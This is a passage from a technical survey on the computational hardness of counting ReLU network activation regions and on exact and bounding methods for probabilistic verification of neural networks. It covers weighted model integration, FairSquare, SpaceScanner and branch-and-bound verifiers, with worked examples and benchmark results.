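| activation region | all inputs with the same activation pattern | 7 |
| proper activation region | an activation region with positive volume | 5 |
| convex region | a piece in the smallest division into polyhedra with one affine function each | 4 |
| open connected region | a maximal connected open set with one affine function | 3 |
| closed connected region | the same for closed sets, which may also join along a thin slice | 3 |
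| affine region | a maximal set with one affine function, connected or not | 3 |

The count never increases from one row to the next. The region sum needs the proper activation regions.

With one hidden layer, counting regions is #P-hard under all six definitions. The proof uses the known result that counting the ways to direct all edges of a graph without creating a cycle is #P-complete. For each edge between nodes i and j, the network has a neuron with pre-activation $x_i-x_j$. Its state records which of the two numbers is larger, and we can draw this as an arrow along the edge. The arrows can't form a cycle, because no number is larger than itself. The regions therefore correspond to the ways of directing the edges without a cycle. For a triangle, the neurons x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃ and x₁ − x₃ have eight patterns, but two of them would form cycles, so there are six regions.

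The average output of the same network is easy to compute. If the inputs are independent standard normal variables, each ReLU($x_i-x_j$) has mean 1/√π ≈ 0.564, so the sum over the triangle's three edges has mean 1.69. For a graph with a thousand edges, the mean is about 564. *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber, 2025) gives fast integration algorithms for networks with one hidden layer in general. Although an average is not a probability, it is an integral over all the regions, and we can compute it without knowing how many regions there are.

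Under the last four definitions, even deciding whether a network with two or more hidden layers has more than one region is NP-hard. With one hidden layer, this takes polynomial time under every definition, by grouping the neurons that switch at the same hyperplane and checking whether their bends cancel. Approximating the number of regions is also hard. The variant network with the cap δ has one open connected region if the formula has no solution and 1 + k·2ⁿ if it has k solutions, so an algorithm that always came within a factor of 2ⁿ of the true count could be used to decide whether a solution exists. That construction has three hidden layers, and Stargalla and colleagues prove a somewhat weaker result for two.

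None of these approximation results covers the two definitions based on activation patterns. It is an open question whether a fast algorithm can approximate those reasonably well, even for networks with one hidden layer.

A program can check in polynomial time whether a given activation pattern's region has positive volume. It can therefore count the regions in polynomial space by going through the patterns one by one and storing only the current pattern and a counter. Its running time is exponential in the number of neurons but polynomial in everything else, such as the number of inputs.

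### A fixed number of inputs

The hard networks described so far all have many inputs. If the number of inputs d and the number of hidden layers L are fixed, enumerating the regions takes polynomial time. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove that for layers of width n, one can list all regions with positive volume in time n^(Ld) times a polynomial in the length of the network's description. Their algorithm is a version of the splitting method we traced earlier. Computing the volumes also takes polynomial time in fixed dimension, so the whole region sum does too if the input is uniform on a box.

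The computation can be slow even though the bound is polynomial in the width. With five inputs and three hidden layers, the exponent is 15, so doubling the width multiplies the bound by 32,768. Trained networks usually stay far below the bound.

In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, Ferlez and Shoukry study a related problem, yes-or-no verification. They show that if the input dimension and the constraints are fixed, it takes polynomial time in the number of neurons for networks with a single hidden layer and for two-level lattice networks, which compute the maximum of several minima of affine functions. They prove these upper bounds with explicit algorithms, so the results don't depend on any unproved assumption. However, a lattice may need exponentially more neurons than a deep network to represent the same function.

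Froese and colleagues show that even networks with one hidden layer are unlikely to allow a running time such as 2^d·n³, where more inputs increase a constant factor but not the power of n. They start from the multicoloured clique problem, which asks whether a graph whose nodes have k colours contains one node of each colour such that all k are connected to each other. Their network has only k inputs, one per colour, and the value of each input selects a node. The nodes have numerical labels such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13, chosen so that no two pairs have the same sum. The sum of two inputs therefore identifies a pair of nodes, and the network can check whether an edge joins them.

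The network's maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the clique exists and at least 1 lower if it doesn't. For three colours, the maximum is 6 if the clique exists and at most 5 otherwise. With a Gaussian input, the probability that the output exceeds 5 is therefore positive exactly when the clique exists. If an algorithm could compute this probability with a running time whose exponent didn't depend on the number of inputs, we could use it to detect cliques with a running time whose exponent didn't depend on k. Complexity theorists assume that no algorithm can detect cliques this way, an assumption written as FPT ≠ W[1].

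Fixing the number of inputs doesn't remove the hardness if the depth can grow. The binary digits of a uniform random number are independent fair coin flips, and a deep network can extract them by repeatedly doubling the number and subtracting the leading digit, so a single input can represent n variables. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network ever gives a positive output is NP-hard with one input and unlimited depth. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) turns a formula into a network with three neurons per layer whose zeros on a set of 2ⁿ inputs correspond one to one to the satisfying assignments, so counting those zeros is at least as hard as counting the assignments. *The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset* (2026) finds the same kind of hardness for exact integrals over a single continuous input.

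### What the refutation in October 2026 changed

Many papers also claim that enumeration is close to the best possible method. They usually rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps. The strong form (SETH) is the conjecture that as clauses are allowed more literals, the number of steps needed approaches that of trying all 2ⁿ assignments.

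Both hypotheses are false. In October 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that solves such formulas in subexponential time for any fixed clause length. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the number of steps is

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\;2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

for n variables and m clauses. The algorithm also counts the solutions, and so does the one in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The counting version of ETH has therefore fallen too, and one can't rescue the lower bounds for probabilities by assuming that counting takes exponential time even if deciding doesn't.

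| Claim | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| no polynomial-time algorithm decides whether f is ever positive | P ≠ NP | open |
| no polynomial-time algorithm computes exact probabilities | P ≠ NP is enough | open |
| the exponent of n must depend on the number of inputs | FPT ≠ W[1] | open |
| the exponent must grow in proportion to the number of inputs | ETH | refuted |
| with two or more hidden layers, counting function-based regions takes exponential time in the number of inputs | ETH | refuted |
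| no integration method converges faster than Monte Carlo on all networks | SETH | refuted |

NP-hardness and #P-hardness survive because they concern polynomial time. The new algorithms are faster than exponential but still far slower than any polynomial.

The claims in the last three rows have lost their proofs, but they may still be true, as Computational Complexity points out about such consequences in general. The loss is substantial for the fourth row. FPT ≠ W[1] rules out a fixed exponent, but it doesn't rule out an exponent like √d. With d = 100 inputs and n = 1,000 neurons, n^d is 10³⁰⁰ and n^√d is 10³⁰. Froese and colleagues needed ETH to rule out a running time of n^√d. Nobody has an algorithm that fast, but we no longer have a reason of this kind to think one is impossible.

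Feischl and colleagues had used SETH to show that no method can improve on Monte Carlo's rate of convergence for all networks, even if it can read all the weights. Whether that is true is now an open question. A weaker limit still holds, which is that no method can run in time polynomial in the size of the network and the number of correct digits, unless P = NP. This is because, in our encoding with ramps, n binary digits of the probability, give or take a few, are enough to tell whether a formula with n variables has a solution.

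The new algorithms don't make any actual region sum faster. Ignoring the hidden constant and using base-2 logarithms, the exponent in the running time, n·log log n/√log n, equals n at 65,536 variables, which is no better than trying all assignments. It falls to n/2 only at 2²⁵⁶ variables. Using the algorithm's own parameters, Stefan Szeider (2026) found in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The speed-up also applies only to problems that translate into 3-SAT without many extra variables. It doesn't apply to travelling-salesman problems, and it probably doesn't apply to networks either, because a formula needs many variables to describe the multiplications and additions in each layer.

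### Why rough estimates are still easy

One can estimate P(f(X) ∈ S) by running the network on random samples of X and counting how often the output lands in S. The number of runs needed for an error of at most 0.01, with high confidence, doesn't depend on how many inputs, neurons or regions the network has. This doesn't contradict #P-hardness, which applies to computing the probability exactly.

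If a formula has 100 variables and one solution, the ramp network gives a positive output with probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or 8 × 10⁻³¹. If the formula had no solution, the probability would be smaller still. An estimate of 0 would have a tiny additive error in both cases, but we couldn't use it to determine whether the formula has a solution.

Limiting the relative error, however, is NP-hard, even to a factor of two. An estimate within a factor of two of the true probability must be zero exactly when that probability is zero. The penalty network's output can be positive only if the formula has a solution, so we could use such an estimate to decide whether a solution exists, which is an NP-complete problem. Randomised algorithms don't avoid this difficulty, because a fast one that was right most of the time would still solve every problem in NP, which complexity theorists consider nearly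 as unlikely as P = NP.

For a single polytope, by contrast, random walks can estimate the volume with a small relative error in polynomial time. They work because the polytope is convex and we already have its inequalities. But the inputs that lead to S can be spread over many regions, and for the formula with one solution, only about one in 2¹⁰⁰ bit patterns contributes. We can estimate the right region's probability once we know the region, but in the worst case we can't find it quickly.

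## How does the same sum arise in probabilistic programs and logic solvers?

A probabilistic program draws some of its values at random. We can find the probability that it takes a certain branch by adding up integrals over its execution paths. If the program contains a ReLU network, each path corresponds to an activation region and the total is a region sum. Logic solvers compute the same sum from a formula, and they can also handle true-or-false variables and conditional probabilities.

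### Every ReLU is an if-statement

This program draws an input from the unit square, runs our two-neuron network and decides whether to brake:

```
x1 ← uniform(0, 1)
x2 ← uniform(0, 1)

z1 ← x1 - x2
if z1 > 0: h1 ← z1   else: h1 ← 0

z2 ← x1 + x2 - 1
if z2 > 0: h2 ← z2   else: h2 ← 0

if h1 + h2 > 1/2: brake   else: continue
```

The three if-statements allow eight paths. Seven are the regions the splitting algorithm found when we treated the threshold 1/2 as an extra neuron, and no input follows the eighth. Three paths end in braking, with probabilities 1/16, 1/16 and 3/16. These add up to 5/16, which is 1 minus the 11/16 we found for P(f ≤ 1/2).

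Software engineers find the conditions for each path by symbolic execution, which means running a program with symbols in place of numbers and recording the condition at each if-statement. *NEUROSPF* (Usman, Noller and colleagues, 2021) applies this to neural networks by translating a trained network into Java code and passing it to Symbolic PathFinder, an existing symbolic execution tool. The user can make either the inputs or the weights symbolic, and symbolic weights help repair a faulty network.

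A feed-forward network with n hidden neurons has at most 2ⁿ paths, because each neuron acts as one if-statement, whereas a program with a loop can have infinitely many.

### Weighted model integration

Weighted model integration (WMI) starts from a logical formula Δ. Its basic statements are Boolean variables, which are true or false, and linear inequalities between real variables. A truth assignment μ marks each basic statement as true or false. A weight function w acts as the density and can use a different expression for each assignment. In the definition that Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024) use in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*,

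$$\mathrm{WMI}(\Delta,w)=\sum_{\mu}\int_{\mu} w_\mu(x)\,dx,$$

where the sum runs over the assignments that satisfy Δ and that some real numbers can produce. The inequalities in each assignment define a convex polytope, just as an activation pattern does.

A ReLU with pre-activation z and output h needs two rules: if z > 0 then h = z, and if z ≤ 0 then h = 0. The formula for the unit-square network is therefore

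$$\begin{aligned}
&0\le x_1\le1,\quad 0\le x_2\le1,\\
&z_1=x_1-x_2,\quad (z_1>0\Rightarrow h_1=z_1),\quad(z_1\le0\Rightarrow h_1=0),\\
&z_2=x_1+x_2-1,\quad (z_2>0\Rightarrow h_2=z_2),\quad(z_2\le0\Rightarrow h_2=0),\\
&f=h_1+h_2.
\end{aligned}$$

All of these conditions must hold together. If we add f ≤ 1/2 and set the weight to 1, four combinations of neuron states satisfy the formula, and their integrals are the same 1/4, 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16 as before. The integrals are over x₁ and x₂ only. The other variables depend on these two, so a solver must substitute them out first. Otherwise it would get zero, because it would be integrating over a two-dimensional surface that has no volume in the full seven-dimensional space.

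Boolean variables let us describe inputs that have no ordinary density. Suppose that a sensor fault, A, occurs with probability 0.1 and restricts x₁ to values of at least 1/2. We add the rule A ⇒ x₁ ≥ 1/2. The weight is 0.9 if A is false. If A is true it is 0.2, because the fault has probability 0.1 and the density on half the square is 2. The inputs with f > 1/2 have a total area of 5/16 and all lie in the right half of the square, so

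$$P(f>\tfrac12)=0.9\cdot\tfrac5{16}+0.2\cdot\tfrac5{16}=0.344.$$

The second term, 0.0625, is the probability of a fault together with an output above 1/2. Dividing it by 0.344 gives 0.18, the probability of a fault given that the output is above 1/2. In general,

$$P(\Gamma\mid\Delta)=\frac{\mathrm{WMI}(\Gamma\wedge\Delta,\,w)}{\mathrm{WMI}(\Delta,\,w)}.$$

Because this is a ratio, the weights don't have to add up to 1. In an example by Morettin and colleagues, they add up to 13/24. The part where a Boolean variable A is true contributes 1/6 to that total, so the probability that A is true is (1/6)/(13/24) = 4/13.

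WMI solvers find the assignments with an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which searches over truth values and checks that the inequalities are consistent. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) explains that a key idea is to leave some statements undecided. For example, a solver can cover "A or B" with two cases, "A" and "B but not A", instead of three. This probably saves little on the ReLUs themselves, because the network usually becomes affine only when the state of every neuron is known.

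### Proving fairness with boxes

*FairSquare* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) used logic solvers to check whether decision programs are fair. The method takes a population program, which draws a random person, and a decision program, which decides what happens to that person.

In their hiring example, the population program draws a college rank from a Gaussian with mean 25 and standard deviation 10, and years of experience from a Gaussian with mean 10 and standard deviation 5. Lower ranks are better, and it adds 5 to the ranks of minority members. The decision program hires anyone whose rank is at most 5 or whose experience minus rank is above −5. The minority's hiring rate must be more than 0.9 times the rate for everyone else.

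We can check this example almost entirely with Φ, because experience minus rank is Gaussian. The hiring rates are about 0.090 and 0.186, so the ratio is 0.48 and the program fails. In a second version, the decision program multiplies experience by 5 before subtracting the rank. The rates are then 0.824 and 0.868, and the program passes with a ratio of 0.95.

The tool FairSquare reaches the same verdicts for programs where no such shortcut exists:

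1. It turns both programs into one formula for the event of interest, such as "minority applicant and hired".
2. It asks an SMT solver for a box that lies entirely inside the set of inputs satisfying the formula.
3. It computes the box's probability as a product of differences of one-dimensional cdfs and adds it to a running total.
4. It excludes the box from the search and asks for another.

The running total is a lower bound on the event's probability. Doing the same for the opposite event gives an upper bound. FairSquare stops as soon as the bounds are close enough to decide whether the ratio exceeds the limit. To find probable boxes early, it approximates each density with a step function that the SMT solver can handle. The step functions only guide the search, so a poor approximation can slow the search but can't make the bounds wrong. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties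 via Concentration* (2018), which presents a rival method based on sampling, notes that FairSquare never gives a wrong answer.

Boxes work well for decision trees that compare one variable at a time with a threshold, but no finite number of boxes can fill a triangle. The problem gets worse with more inputs. In a corner simplex, where all d coordinates are nonnegative and add up to at most 1, the largest box fills d!/d^d of the volume, which is half for two inputs, 22 percent for three and 1.5 percent for six.

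The experiments combined 13 decision programs, trained on income data, with three population models. FairSquare solved 32 of the 39 problems within 15 minutes each, finding 21 fair and 11 unfair. These are the results for the three ReLU networks and the largest linear classifier:

| Decision program | Problems solved | Seconds for the solved problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, 1 hidden neuron | 3 of 3 | 22 to 456 |
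| 2 inputs, 2 hidden neurons | 3 of 3 | 28 to 237 |
| 3 inputs, 2 hidden neurons | 0 of 3 | |
| linear classifier, 6 inputs | 0 of 3 | |

A network with two hidden neurons has at most four regions, so the number of regions can't explain the failures in the third row. The linear classifier has only one region, but even for the simplest population model, with independent variables, FairSquare could only show after 15 minutes that the classifier's fairness ratio was between 0.02 and 35.3. The slanted boundaries are the likely cause in both cases. Three of the seven unsolved problems ran out of time before the search for boxes began, while FairSquare was still simplifying the formula.

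*Enhancing SMT-based Weighted Model Integration by Structure Awareness* (2023) revisits the hiring example with a WMI solver that estimates the ratio itself by integrating over polytopes with random sampling. It also finds the first version unfair and the second fair. The sampling software gives no statistical guarantee on the relative error, so this result is weaker evidence than FairSquare's proof.

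### Finding paths by running the network

*Probabilistic symbolic analysis of neural networks* (Converse, Filieri and colleagues, 2020) uses whole paths instead of FairSquare's boxes. Its tool, SpaceScanner, runs the network on a concrete input and collects the inequalities that describe the input's path. These inequalities define a polytope, and SpaceScanner bounds its probability. It skips later inputs that follow a path it has already seen. This mix of concrete and symbolic execution is called concolic execution.

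The search can stop at any time and still give valid bounds. The lower bound includes none of the unexplored probability and the upper bound includes all of it, as with the sets that StarV drops.

If we draw the test inputs from the input distribution, we tend to find the probable regions first. A region with probability 10⁻⁶ takes about a million draws to find on average. The geometric walk from region to region doesn't have this problem, because it reaches small regions through their neighbours.

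SpaceScanner handled much larger networks than FairSquare. Păsăreanu, Converse and colleagues demonstrated the approach on the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks in *On the probabilistic analysis of neural networks* (2020). For a later case study of how robust these networks are to random disturbances, Boetius and colleagues report average running times of 33 minutes for SpaceScanner and 18 seconds for their own branch-and-bound verifier.

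### One solver for many properties

FairSquare and SpaceScanner each use their own procedure to measure probabilities. Morettin and colleagues instead express the whole task as WMI, so one general solver can check many kinds of requirement. A requirement has the form P(condition on the output | condition on the input) ≥ k.

A yes-or-no verifier can confirm such a requirement if the output condition always holds. If it finds a counterexample, we still don't know whether the probability is above or below k. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) defines probabilistic verification with a similar threshold. To decide whether the requirement holds, we need the probability itself or lower and upper bounds on the same side of the threshold.

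Some properties compare two runs of the same network, so the formula must contain two copies of it. The last column shows how many real variables we then have to integrate over, for a network with d inputs:

| Property | Question | Copies | Real variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| demographic parity | Do two groups have similar acceptance rates? | 1 | d |
| local robustness | Does the class stay the same near a given point? | 1 | d |
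| robustness to noise in one input | Does the noise leave the class unchanged? | 2 | d + 1 |
| monotonicity in one input | Does the output rise with this input? | 2 | d + 1 |
| individual fairness | Do similar people get the same decision? | 2 | 2d |

A second copy can also square the number of regions, because every region of the first copy may combine with every region of the second.

Morettin and colleagues computed demographic parity, robustness to noise and monotonicity for a network that predicts whether someone earns more than $35,000 a year. The network has three inputs (weekly hours, years of experience and hourly wage) and two hidden layers of eight neurons. The input model is a density estimation tree, which splits the data like a decision tree and assigns a constant density to each leaf. They trained one version of the network on unbiased data and another on data in which women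 had lower hourly wages.

Both networks reached 90 percent accuracy, but each had a problem that accuracy didn't measure. The biased network became much less fair as its accuracy improved, even though sex was not one of its inputs. For the unbiased network, a higher hourly wage did not raise the output in about 20 percent of random comparisons. Morettin and colleagues describe this as 20 percent of the input volume, but the calculation compares pairs of inputs. They suspect that the network learned not to use the wage, which would fit the result because the test counts ties as failures.

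The later experiments use a network with three inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. For each of 100 test points, the solver checks whether the predicted class changes with probability above 0.1 within distance ε. The table gives the average time per point. Bound propagation computes a range for each neuron before the search starts and removes the if-statements of stable neurons. The last two values combine the averages that Morettin and colleagues report for three groups of points.

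| ε | Seconds without bound propagation | Seconds with bound propagation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 84 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 276 | 71 |
| 0.15 | | 298 |
| 0.20 | | 939 |

Doubling ε from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the neighbourhood eight times as large and the computation 13 times as long. At ε = 0.2, the class never changed for 72 points, changed with a probability below 0.1 for 16, and changed with a probability above 0.1 for 12. A yes-or-no verifier would report all 28 points with any change as violations.

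The 12 points above the limit took 84 minutes each on average. Morettin and colleagues reduced this to 46 minutes by dividing the problem into up to 16 parts and stopping once the running total passed the limit. Stopping early can't help with the other points, because their totals never reach the limit.

### What the generality costs

The same formula language can describe decision trees, several networks at once and hand-written rules. Morettin and colleagues compared the 96-neuron network with a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, and found that the two disagreed with probability above 0.1 near 12 of 100 test points at ε = 0.1. An earlier version of their work, *A Unified Framework for Probabilistic Verification of AI Systems* (2024), gives a formula for a security gate. One network decides whether a person in a camera image is authorised, another estimates the person's distance,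 and a rule unlocks the gate if the person is authorised and at most four metres away. The paper doesn't compute a probability for the gate. With independent noise on every pixel, the integrals would have at least as many dimensions as the image has pixels.

A structured input model also increases the number of integrals. A density estimation tree with 50 leaves can cut each region into as many as 50 pieces, although each piece is easy to integrate because its density is constant. Most exact solvers require piecewise polynomial densities, so a Gaussian input requires approximation or random sampling.

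General solvers also appear to be slower than geometric methods. With three inputs and 96 neurons, the one-layer formula predicts about 147,500 regions in the entire input space. StarV processed 290 regions per second on an ACAS Xu network, and at that rate these regions would take less than nine minutes. The WMI solver took almost 16 minutes on average for only a neighbourhood with ε = 0.2, where the inputs have a standard deviation of 1. This comparison is rough because the machines, input models and networks differ. One likely reason the solver is slower is that it treats a ReLU like any other if-then-else rule. Morettin and colleagues write that special reasoning procedures for ReLUs would be ideal.

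## What do methods that avoid full enumeration achieve?

We often need only a bound on the probability, not its exact value. If a failure rate must stay below 5 percent, for example, a proof that it is at most 4 percent is enough. Branch-and-bound methods try to prove such bounds by showing that whole pieces of the input space lie inside or outside the target set, without working out which neurons are on. Random sampling is usually much faster but doesn't provide a proof.

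### Proving whole boxes at once

Branch and bound keeps a list of undecided pieces, usually boxes. It starts with the whole input box, a lower bound of 0 on P(f(X) ∈ S) and an upper bound of 1, and repeats these steps:

1. Take the most probable undecided box.
2. Compute a lower and an upper bound on the network's outputs there.
3. If the bounds place every output in S, add the box's probability to the lower bound. If they place every output outside S, subtract it from the upper bound.
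4. Otherwise, split the box in two and put both halves on the list.

As with filtered ProbStars, the gap between the two bounds always equals the probability that is still undecided, so we can stop at any time and still have valid bounds.

Step 2 has to be cheap. If a neuron's pre-activation z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then for any λ between 0 and 1,

$$\lambda z\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

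CROWN, a widely used method, substitutes such lines backwards through the layers to get one linear function above f and one below it, both valid on the whole box. It doesn't require solving linear programs, and a graphics card can process many boxes at once.

For f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and uniform inputs on the unit square, two rounds of splitting along x₁ give four vertical strips:

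| x₁ | Linear bounds on f | Is f ≤ 1/2? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 0 to 0.3 | always |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 0 to 0.6 | undecided |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | 0 to 0.9 | undecided |
| 3/4 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.2 | never, apart from the left edge |

So P(f ≤ 1/2) lies between 0.25 and 0.75. If we cut the second strip at x₂ = 1/2, one neuron is off throughout each half. This proves that f ≤ 1/2 in both halves and raises the lower bound to 0.5. The true value is 0.6875.

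The first strip contains parts of three activation regions, and one calculation settled all three. Bigger networks can allow much larger savings in computation. In the StarV query with 376,352 output sets, about 296,000 were entirely safe. Branch and bound only has to separate those sets from the unsafe ones, not from each other.

The work accumulates at the boundary of the target set. In d dimensions, covering the boundary takes roughly 1/h^(d−1) undecided boxes of side h, and their total volume is proportional to h. Halving the gap therefore takes about 2^(d−1) times as many boxes, which is 16 times for five inputs and 512 times for ten. This estimate assumes that the boxes shrink equally in all directions.

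### Splitting the input space

Boetius and colleagues call their version ProbabilisticVerification (PV). It works with any input distribution that gives boxes a closed-form probability, including mixtures and Bayesian networks. PV handles correlated Gaussian inputs by starting from independent Gaussians and adding a linear layer in front of the network to create the correlations. For a fairness ratio, PV bounds the four probabilities in parallel and combines the bounds with interval arithmetic until the resulting interval lies entirely above or below the limit.

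The probability bounds enclose the true probability if the output bounds are valid. They converge to it if the output has zero probability of lying exactly on the boundary of the target set. Point masses in the output distribution can violate this condition. In the square example, f is exactly 0 on a quarter of the square, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence for the target f ≤ 0. PV also eventually decides any requirement that meets the boundary condition, unless the requirement holds with exact equality, as when a fairness ratio is exactly 0.8.

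The experiments use a splitting rule that these convergence results don't cover. It chooses the input whose split most improves a quick estimate of the output bounds, so it may go indefinitely without splitting some inputs. Splitting the longest side every few steps restores the convergence guarantee, and Boetius and colleagues report that this is about as fast.

PV solved four more problems than FairSquare on the small fairness networks within the 15-minute limit. On the problems both tools solved, PV's median time was 4 seconds and FairSquare's was 44. Both cover the input space with boxes, so PV is probably faster because it replaces FairSquare's logic solver with bounds that are quick to compute.

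A harder test is property 2 of the ACAS Xu networks, with five uniformly distributed inputs. PV ran on an old desktop computer without a graphics card, while ProVe_SLR, a parallel counter, ran on faster hardware. The second column gives ProVe_SLR's exact results, and the others give PV's bounds.

| Network | Exact rate and time | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
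| 4-3 | 1.43%, 8 h 46 min | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% |
| 4-9 | 0.15%, 12 h 21 min | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% |
| 5-8 | 2.20%, 4 h 35 min | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% |

Between one minute and one hour, the gap shrank by a factor of 2.6 for networks 4-3 and 5-8. The estimate above predicts 60^(1/4) = 2.8 for five inputs. If that rate continued, making the one-hour gap ten times smaller would take 10,000 hours. For network 4-9, where failures are rarest, the gap shrank by a factor of 7.4.

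Boetius and colleagues also built a benchmark from US census data, with one to eight input variables and a network of ten neurons. PV checked demographic parity in under 30 minutes for up to seven variables but exceeded the one-hour limit for eight. All the variables are discrete, so one can also check parity by running the network on every possible input. This was faster than PV for up to three variables, but eight variables have 2.4 billion combinations.

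With four variables, the running time barely changed for networks of up to 10,000 neurons. A single layer of that size can have 4 × 10¹⁴ regions if it has four continuous inputs, but this test has only 38,000 possible inputs, so the result may overstate the advantage over enumeration. The larger networks were also no more accurate than the small ones, and Boetius and colleagues say that a proper test needs data for which larger networks are more accurate.

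### Splitting on the neurons' signs

Splitting the input into boxes is impractical for images, because halving every side of a box with 784 dimensions gives 2⁷⁸⁴ smaller boxes. Wang and Tsiotras's method, BaB-prob, therefore splits on whether a neuron is on or off, as the enumeration algorithms do, but stops as soon as it can determine whether P(f(X) ∈ S) is at least a chosen threshold.

Each branch fixes the signs of some neurons. The linear bounds on f and on those neurons' pre-activations define two polytopes. One contains only inputs that belong to the branch and give an output in S, and the other contains all such inputs and possibly others. Their probabilities are lower and upper bounds on the branch's contribution.

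We can follow this on the unit square, again for P(f ≤ 1/2):

| Neurons split | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.750 |
| first | 0.333 | 0.719 |
| both | 0.6875 | 0.6875 |

After both splits, the branches are the four activation regions and the bounds are exact. BaB-prob always finishes because it has finitely many neurons to split. In the worst case, it computes the entire region sum.

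The order of the splits affects how many are needed. The simplest version finishes each layer before starting the next, so the pre-activation of each neuron it splits is known exactly. This worked best on fully connected networks. On convolutional networks, which have far more neurons per layer, it was better to choose neurons by their estimated effect on the output bound and skip those whose sign was too uncertain under the linear bounds. Choosing neurons this way sometimes reduced the number of splits by a factor of 100.

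In the experiments, Wang and Tsiotras added Gaussian noise to an input and asked whether the output stayed correct with probability at least 0.95. Each method had 120 seconds per problem. PROVEN, a method from 2019, computes linear bounds once and never splits. The table shows the share of problems solved, with the better of the two BaB-prob versions in the last column.

| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
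|---|---|---|---|---|
| linearizenn | 4 | 20% | 100% | 95% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| safenlp (text) | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
| handwritten digits | 784 | 19% | 19% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 57% |

PV is better than BaB-prob with four or five inputs but worse with 30 or more. PV relies on processing many boxes in parallel, but it processed at most eight at a time in these tests. Larger batches might have improved its results on the text benchmark but could hardly help with thousands of inputs.

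BaB-prob also has scaling limits. On digit classifiers with ten layers of 1,024 neurons, it solved 57 percent of the problems, while PV and PROVEN each solved 7 percent. The noise was also small, with 99.7 percent of it within a distance of 0.02 from the original image, and smaller noise leaves fewer neurons unstable.

The proof that BaB-prob's bounds are valid assumes exact polytope probabilities. In the experiments, Wang and Tsiotras estimated each probability from 100,000 random samples, so their answers are not certain. They calculate that the confidence exceeds 99.99 percent for more than 99.5 percent of the problems solved. This calculation treats the final list of branches as fixed in advance, but the algorithm uses the estimates to decide when to stop. The real confidence may therefore be somewhat lower.

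### Letting samples choose the cuts

PV cuts boxes in the middle, even if the boundary of the target set runs near one side. Li and colleagues use random samples to find better places to cut. They take the most probable undecided box, run the network on points inside it and keep mainly those whose outputs lie near the boundary. They then fit a regression tree, which divides the box into smaller boxes so that the outputs within each are similar, and use CROWN to try to prove each smaller box safe or unsafe. They call the boxes probabilistic hulls and align them with the axes of the Gaussian input, so that each hull's probability is the product of one-dimensional probabilities.

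The method uses the samples only to choose where to cut, so a bad sample slows the method but can't make the bounds wrong. Li and colleagues also state that the gap between the bounds eventually falls below any chosen size. They adapt the proof from ordinary branch and bound, where every side of every undecided box keeps shrinking. A regression tree doesn't guarantee this shrinking by itself, so the proof needs an extra condition on the cuts.

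They tested the method on property 2 of ACAS Xu with Gaussian inputs, against ProbStars with filtering. For four networks that we met earlier, these are the bounds on the failure probability:

| Network | StarV's exact method | Hulls | Seconds | Filtered ProbStars | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-9 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 to 0.046 | 249 | 0.0003 to 0.120 | 747 |
| 3-1 | 0.0445 | 0.028 to 0.077 | 190 | 0.031 to 0.086 | 274 |
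| 4-7 | 0.0410 | 0.0207 to 0.087 | 382 | 0.0208 to 0.121 | 436 |
| 5-3 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 to 0.027 | 81 | 0 to 0.046 | 145 |

The hulls give narrower bounds in less time, although they ran on a graphics card and the ProbStars ran on ordinary processors. The bounds are narrower only because the upper bounds are tighter. For the first three networks, the ProbStars' lower bounds are slightly better.

About 0.013 of every upper bound probably comes from inputs outside the property's box, since the proven safe probability never exceeds the box's probability of 0.9866. The rest of the gap comes from the stopping rule, because Li and colleagues stop when no single undecided hull has a probability above 10⁻⁵, even if the total is still large. For network 2-9, more than 3,000 undecided hulls must have remained.

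Ordinary branch and bound timed out after two hours on every ACAS Xu network in the tests. That version always cuts the longest side in half, but Boetius and colleagues use a different rule in their own experiments. The result is therefore weak evidence about PV, which also gives valid bounds whenever it stops.

The method already gives loose bounds on the rocket-landing networks, which have nine inputs. Using a graphics card, it took 13 to 34 seconds per query, compared with 117 to 225 seconds for ProbStars. But its gaps ranged from 0.08 to 0.65, and a gap of 0.65 provides almost no information. Hulls also work for other activation functions, such as tanh, which is an advantage over ProbStars. Unlike the bounds of Kofnov and colleagues, they don't require a ReLU approximation of the network.

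### When the input distribution is uncertain

All these methods assume that we know the input distribution. *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks* (Goubault and Putot, 2024) allows it to be partly unknown. For example, we may know only that a sensor error is Gaussian with a mean between −0.1 and 0.1.

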